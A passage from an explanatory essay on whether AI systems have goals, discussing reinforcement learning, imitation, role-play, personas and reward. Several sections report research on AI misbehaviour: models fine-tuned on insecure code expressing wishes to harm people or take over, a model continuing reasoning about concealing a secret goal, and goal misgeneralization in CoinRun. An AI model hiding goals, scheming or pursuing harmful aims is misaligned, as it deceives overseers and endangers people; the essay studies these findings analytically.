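$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $Q(s', a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation.

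Suppose a game offers a coin, which gives 1 point and ends the round, and a key, which gives nothing but opens a door worth 10 points. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each correction is half the error. The first time the system happens to take the key and open the door, the error for opening the door is 10, so that estimate rises to 5. The next time it takes the key, the error for the key is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the key's estimate rises to 2.25. That is more than the coin's 1 point, so the system now prefers the key, although taking the key has never given it a point.

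Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. In his view, something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and work to promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode. Q-learning meets this condition by passing credit backwards from the door to the key. Other reinforcement learning systems meet it by learning a model of the environment and using that model to look ahead.

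Butlin's account is stricter than Sutton's in one respect. Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems, in which the situation never changes and the system only has to learn which of several actions earns the most reward, are not generally agents. The agent with two buttons faces such a problem. It learns from rewards by trial and error, which would be enough for Sutton, but Butlin excludes it because it never has to exploit the effects of its outputs on later inputs. This result is doubtful, because it seems odd that such a system would acquire a goal only when it had to press two buttons in the right order.

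Butlin connects goals to a standard theory of biological function, on which a heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection kept hearts for pumping it. An effect isn't a function just because it helps something persist. A gas leak may last because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, but overcoming people isn't the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in counting both natural selection and learning from feedback as processes that create functions. He adds that a goal belongs to a whole system and exists only when we can explain the system's outputs by what they tend to contribute to later reward. The history of reward also determines what counts as success, so taking the coin is a mistake for the game-playing system because of the reward that shaped its other choices.

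### Butlin on language models

Butlin applies this to GPT-3 and PaLM, two language models from 2020 and 2022. During pretraining, their outputs don't affect their later inputs, so they can't learn to exploit such effects. When the models are in use, software adds each output to the next input, so choosing a word for what it makes possible later would be useful. But pretraining never rewarded that ability, so Butlin concludes that the models are not agents.

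This fills a gap in Sutton's argument, because he didn't explain why a fact about pretraining should matter once a model is in use. On Butlin's account, it matters because pretraining explains the model's outputs in use. A base model's words may influence a reader, but the influence of similar words on past readers doesn't explain why the model produces them.

Butlin imagines a base model that chooses a word partly by working out which words could follow. He says this still wouldn't be agency if the model did it only to predict the next word, rather than to influence what it will receive.

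Butlin's account differs from Sutton's on Dong and colleagues' model, which writes out its reasoning before guessing the next token and earns a reward for a correct guess. Each line of reasoning becomes part of the input for the next, and training reinforced lines that led to a correct guess. The model therefore seems to meet Butlin's condition, although its outputs affect only its own notes and not the text it is predicting. If we treat the whole chain of reasoning as a single output, however, the model is in the same position as the agent with two buttons. Butlin's condition doesn't specify which description to use, and the same uncertainty applies to post-training that rewards only a finished answer.

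Butlin also describes a way for a language model to become part of an agent without training on rewards. A model that has learned from human dialogue may be good at predicting how a user would respond to a message. If a chatbot could also evaluate possible future states of the conversation, and use both abilities to select its messages, it could act for the sake of later results. For example, a developer could write a program that gets five possible messages from a base model, has the model predict the customer's answer to each, and sends the one most likely to lead to a sale. The base model would still be trained only on prediction. The goal would belong to the whole program, because the model just supplies the predictions.

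He develops this possibility in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), which distinguishes several forms of agency. Reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Those that search forward through a model of their environment can do something more, which he thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons. DQN takes the key because earlier rewards raised its estimate of the value of doing so, whereas a system that searches can take the key because it calculates at that moment that the key will open the door.

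### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. The definition depends on how the system would respond to this hypothetical change, not on its history. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water completely, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so blocking the water isn't its goal.

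Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, and give the mouse enough trials to notice. Choosing left now has the 70% chance, so the mouse should switch. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice sends the mouse to the wrong side 75% of the time.

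Further interventions show that the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting to the cheese. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a general procedure and prove that it correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, given several assumptions, including that every agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

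The result depends heavily on whether the process that created a system counts as part of it. A thermostat in use doesn't count as an agent by itself, because it won't adapt if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have made it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count. Kenton and colleagues say that a reinforcement learning policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, but the training process is. Butlin disagrees about the frozen policy, because he thinks a system that can no longer learn still acts as a result of the right kind of learning.

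In a comment on *Discovering Agents*, the post that announced the paper, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, one of the researchers, replied that people would have evolved different reflexes in a different environment, and he called a reflex the result of "an agentic decision by evolution". He distinguished things that inherit their agency in this way from "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

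A base model fits this scheme less well than a thermostat does. Suppose an engineer connects one to a heater so that the word "on" starts the heater and "off" stops it, then later swaps the wires. If the model is frozen, the probabilities it gives the two words in the same context won't change. Retraining it on the same books and web pages won't help, because the wires don't affect that text. A reinforcement learning system rewarded for keeping the room warm would, if retrained after the swap, learn to output "off" when the room was cold. So even if adaptation through retraining counts, it doesn't give the base model a goal about the room.

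The base model might respond correctly if its prompt described the swap. Kenton and colleagues count this sort of adaptation in people, who can be told about a change. But a base model's response depends on what the text is about, since a story about a careless caretaker might continue with the wrong word.

Retraining does adapt the base model to a change in how the training procedure scores it. If the procedure gave double weight to predicting verbs, retraining would produce a model that was better at predicting them. By this test, pretraining as a whole is an agent whose goal is a good prediction score. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar result in their analysis of actor-critic learning. In such a system, the critic predicts the reward and the actor chooses the actions that the critic rates highly. Their procedure identifies the critic as a separate agent whose goal is accurate prediction.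 Neither part alone has the goal of getting more reward, but the two together do. The result for pretraining supports Patel's original answer that the goal is next-token prediction, but only for the training process and not for the finished model, and it doesn't make the goal substantive in Sutton's sense.

The short definition must also be applied carefully to predictions that influence what they predict. In the festival example, a newspaper's forecast $p$ changed the chance of selling out to $0.1 + 0.8p$, and repeated retraining led to a forecast of 0.5. If readers responded less strongly, so that the chance was $0.3 + 0.6p$, retraining would lead to 0.75. The forecaster would adapt to the change in its influence, but only because that influence changed the results it had to match. Retraining doesn't choose the forecast with the highest expected score, so the festival case also violates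 an assumption of Kenton and colleagues' proof.

### A perfect copy of AlphaZero

The two accounts are easiest to compare by asking whether a system that copies a player with a clear goal has that goal too. Suppose a developer records AlphaZero's moves in a huge number of chess positions and trains a second network to predict them, using the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. A real copy would make errors, but suppose this one plays the same move as the frozen AlphaZero in every position. It beats almost everybody, yet it has never received a reward for winning, and none of its outputs during training affected the next position it saw.

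Butlin says that copies of this kind are not agents. Winning explains the copy's moves only indirectly, by explaining why AlphaZero made them. The copy's training would have worked the same way if the recorded moves had come from a player trying to lose. He calls talk of instrumental value here "merely an interpretative gloss" on the function that the copy learned.

The difference in history also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose AlphaZero misjudges a certain position and loses its queen, and the copy does the same. The move makes winning less likely, so it is a failure by the standard that shaped AlphaZero. But the copy was shaped to match the record, and by that standard its move is a success.

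The result of the counterfactual test is more complicated. If the chess authorities reversed the rules so that a player won by getting checkmated, and DeepMind retrained AlphaZero under them, it would learn to get itself checkmated. The copy, if retrained on the old records, would still play ordinary chess. It would change only if the developer collected new moves from the retrained AlphaZero, so the adaptation would have come from AlphaZero.

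The two systems can differ even without retraining. If engineers changed the rules in AlphaZero's search program, the search would correctly score the new way of winning whenever it reached the end of a game. AlphaZero would still misjudge many earlier positions, because its network was trained under the old rules. A copy that goes straight from a position to a move would keep playing as it did before the change.

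A test based on present dispositions depends only on what the systems tend to do now. Under the ordinary rules, the copy responds to every threat and trap as AlphaZero does, and an opponent who assumes the copy plays to win will predict its moves as accurately as AlphaZero's. By this test, if AlphaZero aims to win, so does the copy.

| Test | What it tells us | Frozen AlphaZero | The copy | A base model |
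|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Why the system behaves as it does, and what counts as a mistake | Aims to win | Does not aim to win | No goal |
| Counterfactual, without retraining | Whether the system itself adjusts when its actions have different effects | Partly adjusts, through its search | Does not adjust | May adjust if the text describes the change |
| Counterfactual, with retraining | Whether the process that made the system adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts only if it gets new moves to copy | Adjusts to a new way of scoring predictions, not to new effects of its outputs |
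| Present dispositions | What the system tends to bring about now | Aims to win | Aims to win | No one outcome across different texts |

The copy's present dispositions are enough to predict how it will play. The counterfactual test is needed to judge whether it will cope with new rules, and the historical test is the right one for explaining where its skill came from. These tests conflict only if having a goal must mean the same thing in each case, and Butlin doesn't claim that it does. He says his account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behavior to be goal-directed rather than habitual. So he can deny that the copy is an agent in his sense and still allow that it has a goal in some other sense.

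### Can identical weights have different goals?

AlphaZero and its copy differ internally, so a critic of the historical test needs a case without that difference. Suppose two networks have exactly the same weights, but one was trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation. This is very unlikely, but possible in principle. The networks would give the same output for every input, under any rules, and would change in the same way if they were trained further in the same way. No experiment on them could reveal which was which, yet on Butlin's account only the one trained by reinforcement learning has the goal of winning.

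Copying a file doesn't raise the same difficulty, because the rewards that shaped the original network's weights also explain why the copied weights are as they are. But if an engineer mixes up her files and can't tell which network learned from rewards and which from imitation, she can still predict what either network will do as well as she could before.

Philosophers know this objection from the case of Swampman, an exact physical replica of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains that many people have the intuition that Swampman's thoughts would be about things just as ours are. This is a problem for Dretske and others who hold that the content of thoughts depends on history. Butlin accepts the consequence for agency, that Swampman wouldn't immediately be an agent. But if Swampman snatched his hand out of a fire and went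 to look for cold water, it would be very strange to deny that he wanted to cool his hand.

Those who think history matters can reply that some differences are real even if examining the objects wouldn't reveal them. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. This is a good reply about standards of success, since losing the same queen can be a failure for one network and a faithful reproduction for the other. It is much less convincing about abilities. Sutton follows McCarthy in defining intelligence by the ability to achieve goals. If Sutton relied on Butlin's account of goals, he would have to say that only one of two networks with identical abilities was intelligent.

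Definitions that depend on a system's present internal organisation avoid this problem, because they classify identical networks the same way. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) defines an agent as a system whose internal architecture is capable of agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the essential property to be the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. AlphaZero plausibly has this ability, because it compares the continuations of different moves. The copy has it only if its network does the same internally, which nobody could tell from its moves alone. Butlin's slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, which are about whether AI systems could have good or bad feelings, make the related point that the value network of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, evaluates possible future positions during play without any rewards or learning.

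In the 2022 paper, Butlin objects that accounts based on what a system does in the moment can't easily distinguish AlexNet from DQN, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. That is a good reason to use history to explain why DQN plays as it does, but a network that reliably wins at chess can still have winning as a learned goal, in the sense of an outcome it tends to bring about. So a system can have a learned goal without having learned from the consequences of its own actions, provided its training data come from a system that did.

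AlphaZero was easy for the copy to imitate because AlphaZero plays to win in every game. But a base model learns from the writing of millions of people who wanted different things, including some who wrote about characters trying to lose.

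## Can a model trained only to imitate take on the goals of those it imitates?

A system need not adopt its training objective as its own goal. Evolution favoured people who had surviving children, yet someone working out a sum isn't trying to have children, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Scott Alexander uses this comparison in his 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* to answer people who call language models mere next-token predictors. He argues that they confuse the process that shaped a system with what happens inside it.

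Alexander describes a study at Anthropic of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The researchers found that the network represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions on curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. They found no list of how often a break follows each piece of a word.

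He admits that the comparison with evolution is slightly off, because evolution is more like the company that designs a model, while next-token prediction is more like a process in the brain. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will receive next and adjusts its connections accordingly. Knowing that tigers pounce helps someone who meets one predict what she will see and feel.

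The essay is about whether models think, and its argument is weaker when applied to goals. Expecting a tiger to pounce is different from wanting to get away. People want to get away partly because their ancestors who fled from tigers left more children than those who didn't. Evolution selected animals by the results of their actions, which directly favored animals that pursue food and safety. Pretraining doesn't select models by the results of what they write, so the comparison with evolution shows that a model's goals could differ from its training objective, but not that pretraining gives it goals. If pretraining does, those goals probably come from the people who wrote the text.

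### Modelling the writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting what people write can lead a model to represent what they want. He uses a standard account of action, in which a writer's beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ lead to an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention leads to a text $U$. The model sees only the texts, whose probabilities are

$$P(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} P(B,D)\,P(I \mid B,D)\,P(U \mid I)$$

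The opening of a text is evidence of the writer's aims, and those aims help predict the rest, so a model that infers them can achieve a lower loss. Andreas claims that current models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the model's output much as the writer's own mental state affects what she writes.

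Andreas demonstrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 documents, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed the statements in a set A, a third believed those in a different set B, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. No document named its author's type. He trained a small network to predict these documents, then used a simple probe to predict the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth position. The probe was right 98% of the time.

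If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, hardly any method could do better. An author who believes everything has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing all five statements from the same set, and then looks just like an author who believes only that set. A third of the authors believe everything, so even the best guess is wrong in 1 case out of 48, or about 2%.

The network also used this information when it wrote. When Andreas set its initial state to the average state for authors who believed set A, it produced text of that type 89% of the time. He doesn't conclude that the network shares those authors' beliefs. Without such a setting, it writes like one type of author in one document and contradicts itself in the next.

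Andreas has less direct evidence about goals in real models than about statements of belief, which are simpler. He uses results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully with an ordinary prompt. This rose to 58% when the prompt said that a Professor Smith had considered the answers carefully, and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither of these two prompts contained the answers to the test questions, so Andreas takes the difference to show that the model can simulate an author who wants to tell the truth.

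But a professor also probably knows more than a conspiracy theorist, so the prompts changed the author's apparent knowledge and desires together. The experiment therefore can't show which affected the answers. A better test would compare an honest professor with one who wants to mislead students. Andreas describes the evidence as showing narrow slices of beliefs and desires that are useful for particular tasks.

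### Simulated characters and played roles

A biographer can understand exactly what Napoleon wanted without wanting it herself. Unlike the biographer, a language model that has inferred what a person wants can then produce that person's next words.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model's imitation in two ways. In the simpler description, a chat system built on the model plays a role, which the prompt sets and the conversation gradually changes. In the other, which they credit to the pseudonymous writer Janus, the model and its sampling software form a simulator that can generate an endless number of characters. They find the simulator description more exact because an actor usually studies one part in advance, while the model maintains a range of possible characters.

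One illustration is the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks the system to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the system only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and regenerates the reply several times, the system may name different objects that all fit its earlier answers, because it had not chosen one at the start.

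A character's goal can be open in the same way. Suppose a story begins with a woman waiting outside a bank. In one continuation she is planning a robbery and in another she is meeting her sister, but she has neither goal until the text establishes one.

In the role-play description, the chat system acts as if it had the character's goal. In the simulator description, only the character appears to have the goal. Shanahan and colleagues say that the simulator has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions", and so isn't secretly using its characters to get what it wants.

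The game of twenty questions doesn't prove this, since a system could leave the object open and still reliably try to finish the game. The game shows only that consistent answers don't guarantee the system has settled on an object. Shanahan and colleagues also note that the system could commit to an object by recording it in hidden notes. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can do this, and a goal recorded in that reasoning could similarly guide everything that follows.

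### Whose goal is it when a character books a flight?

Suppose a developer connects a base model to an airline's booking system. The prompt describes Maya, a conscientious travel agent whose customer has to be in Lisbon by Friday. Software carries out any booking command that appears in Maya's lines. The model writes a command, and the airline charges the customer's card.

The charge to the customer is real even though Maya is fictional. Shanahan and colleagues discuss similar cases involving email, social media and bank accounts. They concede that when role-play has real effects, the distinction between an agent that acts for itself and one that only role-plays doing so "starts to look a little moot".

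Real effects don't show whose goal it is, though, because a leaking pipe has real effects without having a goal. Making the flight unavailable is a more informative test. If the system then tries another airline, a nearby airport or a train, the goal of reaching Lisbon by Friday explains its behaviour as well as it would explain a human agent's. Maya can't be the one pursuing this goal, since she exists only in the text. The network alone is also a poor candidate, because it would continue a story about a lazy agent just as well.

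The best candidate for what has the goal is the whole running system, meaning the network, the software and the text about Maya together. The customer assigned the goal, and the network learned in pretraining how conscientious agents behave. As long as Maya remains conscientious in the text, the system tends to get people to Lisbon.

That dependence on the text makes the goal fragile. After three error messages, the most likely continuation may be that Maya apologises and gives up, even if a fourth airline has seats. AlphaZero, by contrast, still plays to win after three bad moves. People sometimes get discouraged and give up too, but a base model could do so merely because characters in such stories usually do.

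### Personas after post-training

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and were unsure how far their description still applies after reinforcement learning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that much of it does still apply. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, a user who talks to Claude is mostly talking to the Assistant.

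Betley and others found in 2025 that a model further trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though nothing in the code mentioned either. Marks and colleagues suggest explaining such results by asking what sort of character would answer an ordinary request with dangerous code. A malicious character is more likely to do so than a helpful one, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious in general.

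If this explanation is right, the wider change should disappear when the user explicitly asks for insecure code, because supplying it is then no longer evidence of malice. In 2025 two groups of researchers tried training of this kind, which they call inoculation prompting, and the models did not become broadly malicious. The training answers were essentially the same with or without the request, so the result is hard to explain by the code alone.

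A model can also learn a character from descriptions instead of examples. In 2023 Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although they had never shown it an example of Pangolin doing so.

In another case, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private line of reasoning about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued it by naming the goal as making paperclips, a well-known goal of dangerous AI systems in stories. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. They think the model picked a goal that suited the character of a scheming AI. The example is good evidence that a model can borrow a stated goal from its training text, but because the goal was borrowed to fit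 a character, it is poor evidence that the model would act to make paperclips.

All this supports the idea that pretraining gives an assistant traits that developers never trained directly, but it leaves open whether the system has goals besides the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues contrast two possibilities. The model may run the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, with no aims beyond producing plausible text, or it may have its own agency and play the Assistant for its own reasons. Anthropic says it is unsure whether post-training gives the model goals of its own, and that longer and more intensive post-training might make future models less like personas.

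### Chess learned from records

Chess makes it easier to test what a model learns by imitation, because nearly all players want to win and their success is easy to measure. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) describes an early attempt, in which a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters produced plausible moves after further training on archives of games. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues asked whether such a model could play better than every player it had imitated.

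The researchers took records of about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the record one character at a time. It was given the moves and result of each game, but not the players' ratings, a picture of the board or the rules. The researchers rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. The model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

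The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the software follows the probabilities exactly, and near 0 it almost always takes the likeliest option. With the temperature near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

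Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose three players face the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that neither of the others makes. A model that matches their combined record gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each of the three mistakes 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do. At a temperature near 0, it plays the best move every time, although each player usually misses it.

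The researchers also prove that, in a simplified setting where all players are equally represented in every position, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 can't outperform the best player it copies. Its expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's.

In 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to near 0 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the voting explanation, since weaker players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to improve because those players' moves are less varied, leaving fewer individual errors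 for a vote to remove. In common positions, they measured less variety at higher ratings, but three groups of players provide limited evidence about the cause.

Imitation can therefore produce a better player than any in the data, but the model doesn't have to be trying to win for this to happen. A position in which most players make the same mistake would distinguish a model that is trying to win from one that picks the most common move. If 60% of players take a pawn and lose a rook as a result, a model that picks the most common move will always take the pawn, while a player who is trying to win and looks far enough ahead won't. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors by following the majority is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

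The vote preserves what the players have in common, which is mostly that they want to win. Like the copy of AlphaZero, the model tends to bring about an outcome that its training never rewarded. If all the players had been trying to lose, the same procedure might have produced a model that was unusually good at losing. People who write ordinary text share no such aim, so a base model needs a prompt to narrow down whose aims it should follow.

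### Mistaking a choice for evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a more serious limit on imitation. In their example, one closed box holds a prize and another holds a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns to predict the expert's choices and what the expert finds.

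Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the expert opens. If an observer sees the expert open box 1, the prize must be there:

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

Now the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. In its records, the expert opens each box half the time, so the model picks one at random. If it picks box 1, that choice becomes part of its input. In every record where the expert opened box 1, the prize was inside, so the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although its real chance is one half.

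The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which statisticians write as $do(a=1)$. Opening a box at random doesn't depend on where the prize is, so it provides no information about that:

$$P(\theta=1 \mid do(a=1)) = P(\theta=1) = \tfrac12$$

This mistake also affects what the model does next. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers, in which the best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model initially assigns a 20% probability to lever 3 being the best. Suppose it pulls lever 3 and wins nothing.

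| How the model treats its own pull | Weight for lever 3 | Weight for each other lever | New probability that lever 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if the expert had made it | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 33% |
| As an intervention | 0.25 | 0.75 | 8% |

The deluded model becomes more confident in lever 3 after the lever fails, because it counts its own pull as expert advice. In the published simulations, each method had three runs of 20 rounds. The deluded model settled on a wrong lever in two of its three runs. In all three runs with the correct calculation, the model tried several levers and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

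A language model can make the same error with words. In transcripts of human travel agents, "your flight is confirmed" usually comes after the agent has seen a confirmation on a screen. If Maya's lines include that sentence by chance, the model will then predict text as if the flight were booked, and it may move on to the hotel without issuing the booking command.

More recordings don't solve the problem. Suppose the expert in a recording opened box 2 and the model, learning from it, chooses box 1. The recording doesn't show what would have happened after that choice. The developer can't switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 1, because the prize was in a different place that time. Ortega and colleagues say the problem remains even if the data include every possible sequence of events. The developer needs a further assumption about what the expert knew.

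Asking the model to succeed doesn't reliably help either. For example, a model prompted to continue the story of a man who becomes a millionaire overnight might have him buy a lottery ticket, because that happens in many such stories. The prompt implies that the ticket will win, which a real person who wants to be rich wouldn't know when buying one.

Ortega and colleagues propose to correct the error by training the model on situations that result from its own choices. The model predicts which box the expert would open, then picks a box itself and sees what is inside. The expert, who knows where the prize is, reveals the right choice, and training raises the probability the model gives that choice. The model also learns to predict the contents of the box it opened. Since it finds the prize only half the time, its confidence that it will find the prize falls to one half. If the same boxes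 appear again after it has found a frog in box 1, the expert's answer will be box 2, so the model learns to rely on what it found rather than on what it chose.

This is environmental feedback, but nothing rewards the model for finding the prize. After training, its weights can stay fixed and it will still adapt its choices to what it sees. So imitation can produce a system that finds out how to achieve the expert's goal, provided the expert also responds to the model's own attempts.

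The problem is small when the model can see whatever guided the expert. A chess record contains every move, and neither player has hidden pieces, which may partly explain why imitation works so well in chess. But the record leaves out how good the players are. If a model sampled at a high temperature blunders by chance, it may treat the blunder as evidence that the players are beginners, and play worse from then on.

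Post-training a model on its own attempts should reduce such errors even without an expert, because a model acting as a travel agent will fail the task if it writes "confirmed" before booking the flight.

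## Do models trained with rewards have goals, and how is that measured?

Post-training with rewards gives a model a standard for choosing what to write and experience of the results of its own choices, both of which a base model lacks. But rewards differ in what they measure, and in some kinds of post-training the model's output still has almost no effect on the inputs the model receives next.

### What the reward is about

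Training on human preferences usually rewards a single reply. The model's early words affect its later ones, but the episode ends before anyone responds to the reply or acts on it. Suppose a customer asks for a flight on Friday without naming a destination. A rater who sees only the next reply may prefer a list of popular flights to a question about the destination, so training on that rating makes the list more likely. Rewarding whole conversations would make the question more likely, because asking it leads to a better conversation.

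Early chat models behaved roughly as this predicts. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Hong and others, which found that language models didn't optimise for how a conversation turned out and failed to ask clarifying questions. Developers can also reward whole conversations, so this limit applies to the usual arrangement, not to human feedback in general.

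Even a reward for single replies undermines part of Sutton's case. He argued that a language model has no goal because no reply counts as better than another, but after preference training some replies do. He also calls the reward function arbitrary, so he can't rule out approval as a reward just because it comes from people. His remaining objection is that raters judge a reply before anyone has seen its effects. Usually a reward model scores the replies during training, so often nobody has even read them.

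When a model is trained on problems with checked answers, its reward depends on whether its solution is correct. Its reasoning affects what it writes next but can't change the problem. Sutton accepts that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but in Sequoia Capital's interview he claims that no AI system learns a model of how its world works and then plans with it. Systems can plan in mathematics and board games without this learning, he says, because people already know how each move changes the situation. He allows for an occasional counterexample, and MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, is an obvious one. Javed narrows the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. Both versions of the objection are about what a model knows, and a system can have a goal while knowing little about how to achieve it.

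Long tasks with tools come closest to the interaction with an environment that Sutton describes. A coding agent's edits determine which error messages it receives next, and the tests at the end measure correctness without relying on anyone's opinion of the code.

Sutton and Javed would still object that people built the world in which this happens. When the Sequoia interviewer pointed out that companies train self-driving cars largely in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator. He assumes they trained a car, found that the real road differed from the simulated one, and corrected the simulator. In that case, the engineers were learning from the real world on the car's behalf. He wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience so they can correct the errors themselves.

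An agent can have a goal in a world that people built, as a chess program does, but the objection is relevant to what the goal is about. When the reward depends on tests that people wrote in advance, any program that passes them all is rewarded, even if it fails its users.

Cursor partly avoids this problem by updating its model from user data, but Javed finds the method inefficient because one user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with thousands of others.

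| Kind of training | What the feedback measures | What the model's output changes during training | Sutton's likely view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference ratings of single replies | Whether a person would prefer the reply | Only the rest of the reply | Rejects it, because the judgment comes before the effects |
| Checked answers | Whether the answer or proof is correct | The model's own working, or the state of a proof | Accepts finding a proof as a goal |
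| Long tasks with tools | Whether the files or records end up as required | What the tools return next | Accepts a standard of success, but in a world that people built |
| Updates from real use | How users respond to the output | What real users do next | Closest to what he wants, though still too slow and too general |

### Why the reward doesn't settle the goal

In a 2022 post called *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that we can't conclude a model has a reward as its goal just because it was trained to earn that reward. In his view, a reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, which leaves open what the trained model will aim for.

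The update rule makes the point clearer. In a simple policy-gradient method, the change to the weights after an attempt is proportional to

$$(R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $R$ is the reward for the attempt and $b$ is the average reward. In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 attempts passed, $b$ is 0.25, so each token of a successful attempt gets a push of 0.75 towards being more likely, and each token of a failed attempt gets a push of 0.25 the other way. The reward only sets the direction and size of the push. Unless the developers add it to the prompt, the network never receives it as input, so the network need not represent the reward at all in order to learn from it.

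Turner didn't rule out that a system could come to aim at reward. A model trained on text about reinforcement learning might infer that it is being graded and try to get a high grade. But researchers would have to show that training produced this aim, because the formula doesn't guarantee it.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper by Di Langosco, Koch and others, gives the best-known example of a gap between reward and goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level full of obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it and continued to the end. It still jumped over the obstacles competently on its way to the wrong place.

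The reward was correct, since it was for reaching the coin throughout training. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 levels with the coin at the end. An agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end both earn 1,000 rewards. The reward therefore doesn't favour either, and another million levels of the same kind wouldn't change that. If the developers move the coin off the route in 20 of the 1,000 levels, running to the end earns only 980 rewards. The reward then favours seeking the coin, but only by 2%.

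Sutton told Patel something closely related. If several solutions fit the training problems and only some of them carry over well to new situations, he said, nothing in gradient descent makes it find a good one. He didn't apply this to goals, but it is a problem for his habit of identifying an agent's goal with its reward. Judged by its reward, the CoinRun agent makes a mistake when it passes the coin, but an observer predicting where it will go next should expect it to run to the end of the level.

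Butlin's appeal to the history of learning doesn't clearly settle the matter either. The agent reached both the coin and the end before every reward, so both help to explain why it learned to run right. Saying that only the coin mattered, because it triggered the reward, identifies what the training was for but makes the learned goal useless for predicting the agent's behaviour in the cases where we most need to predict it.

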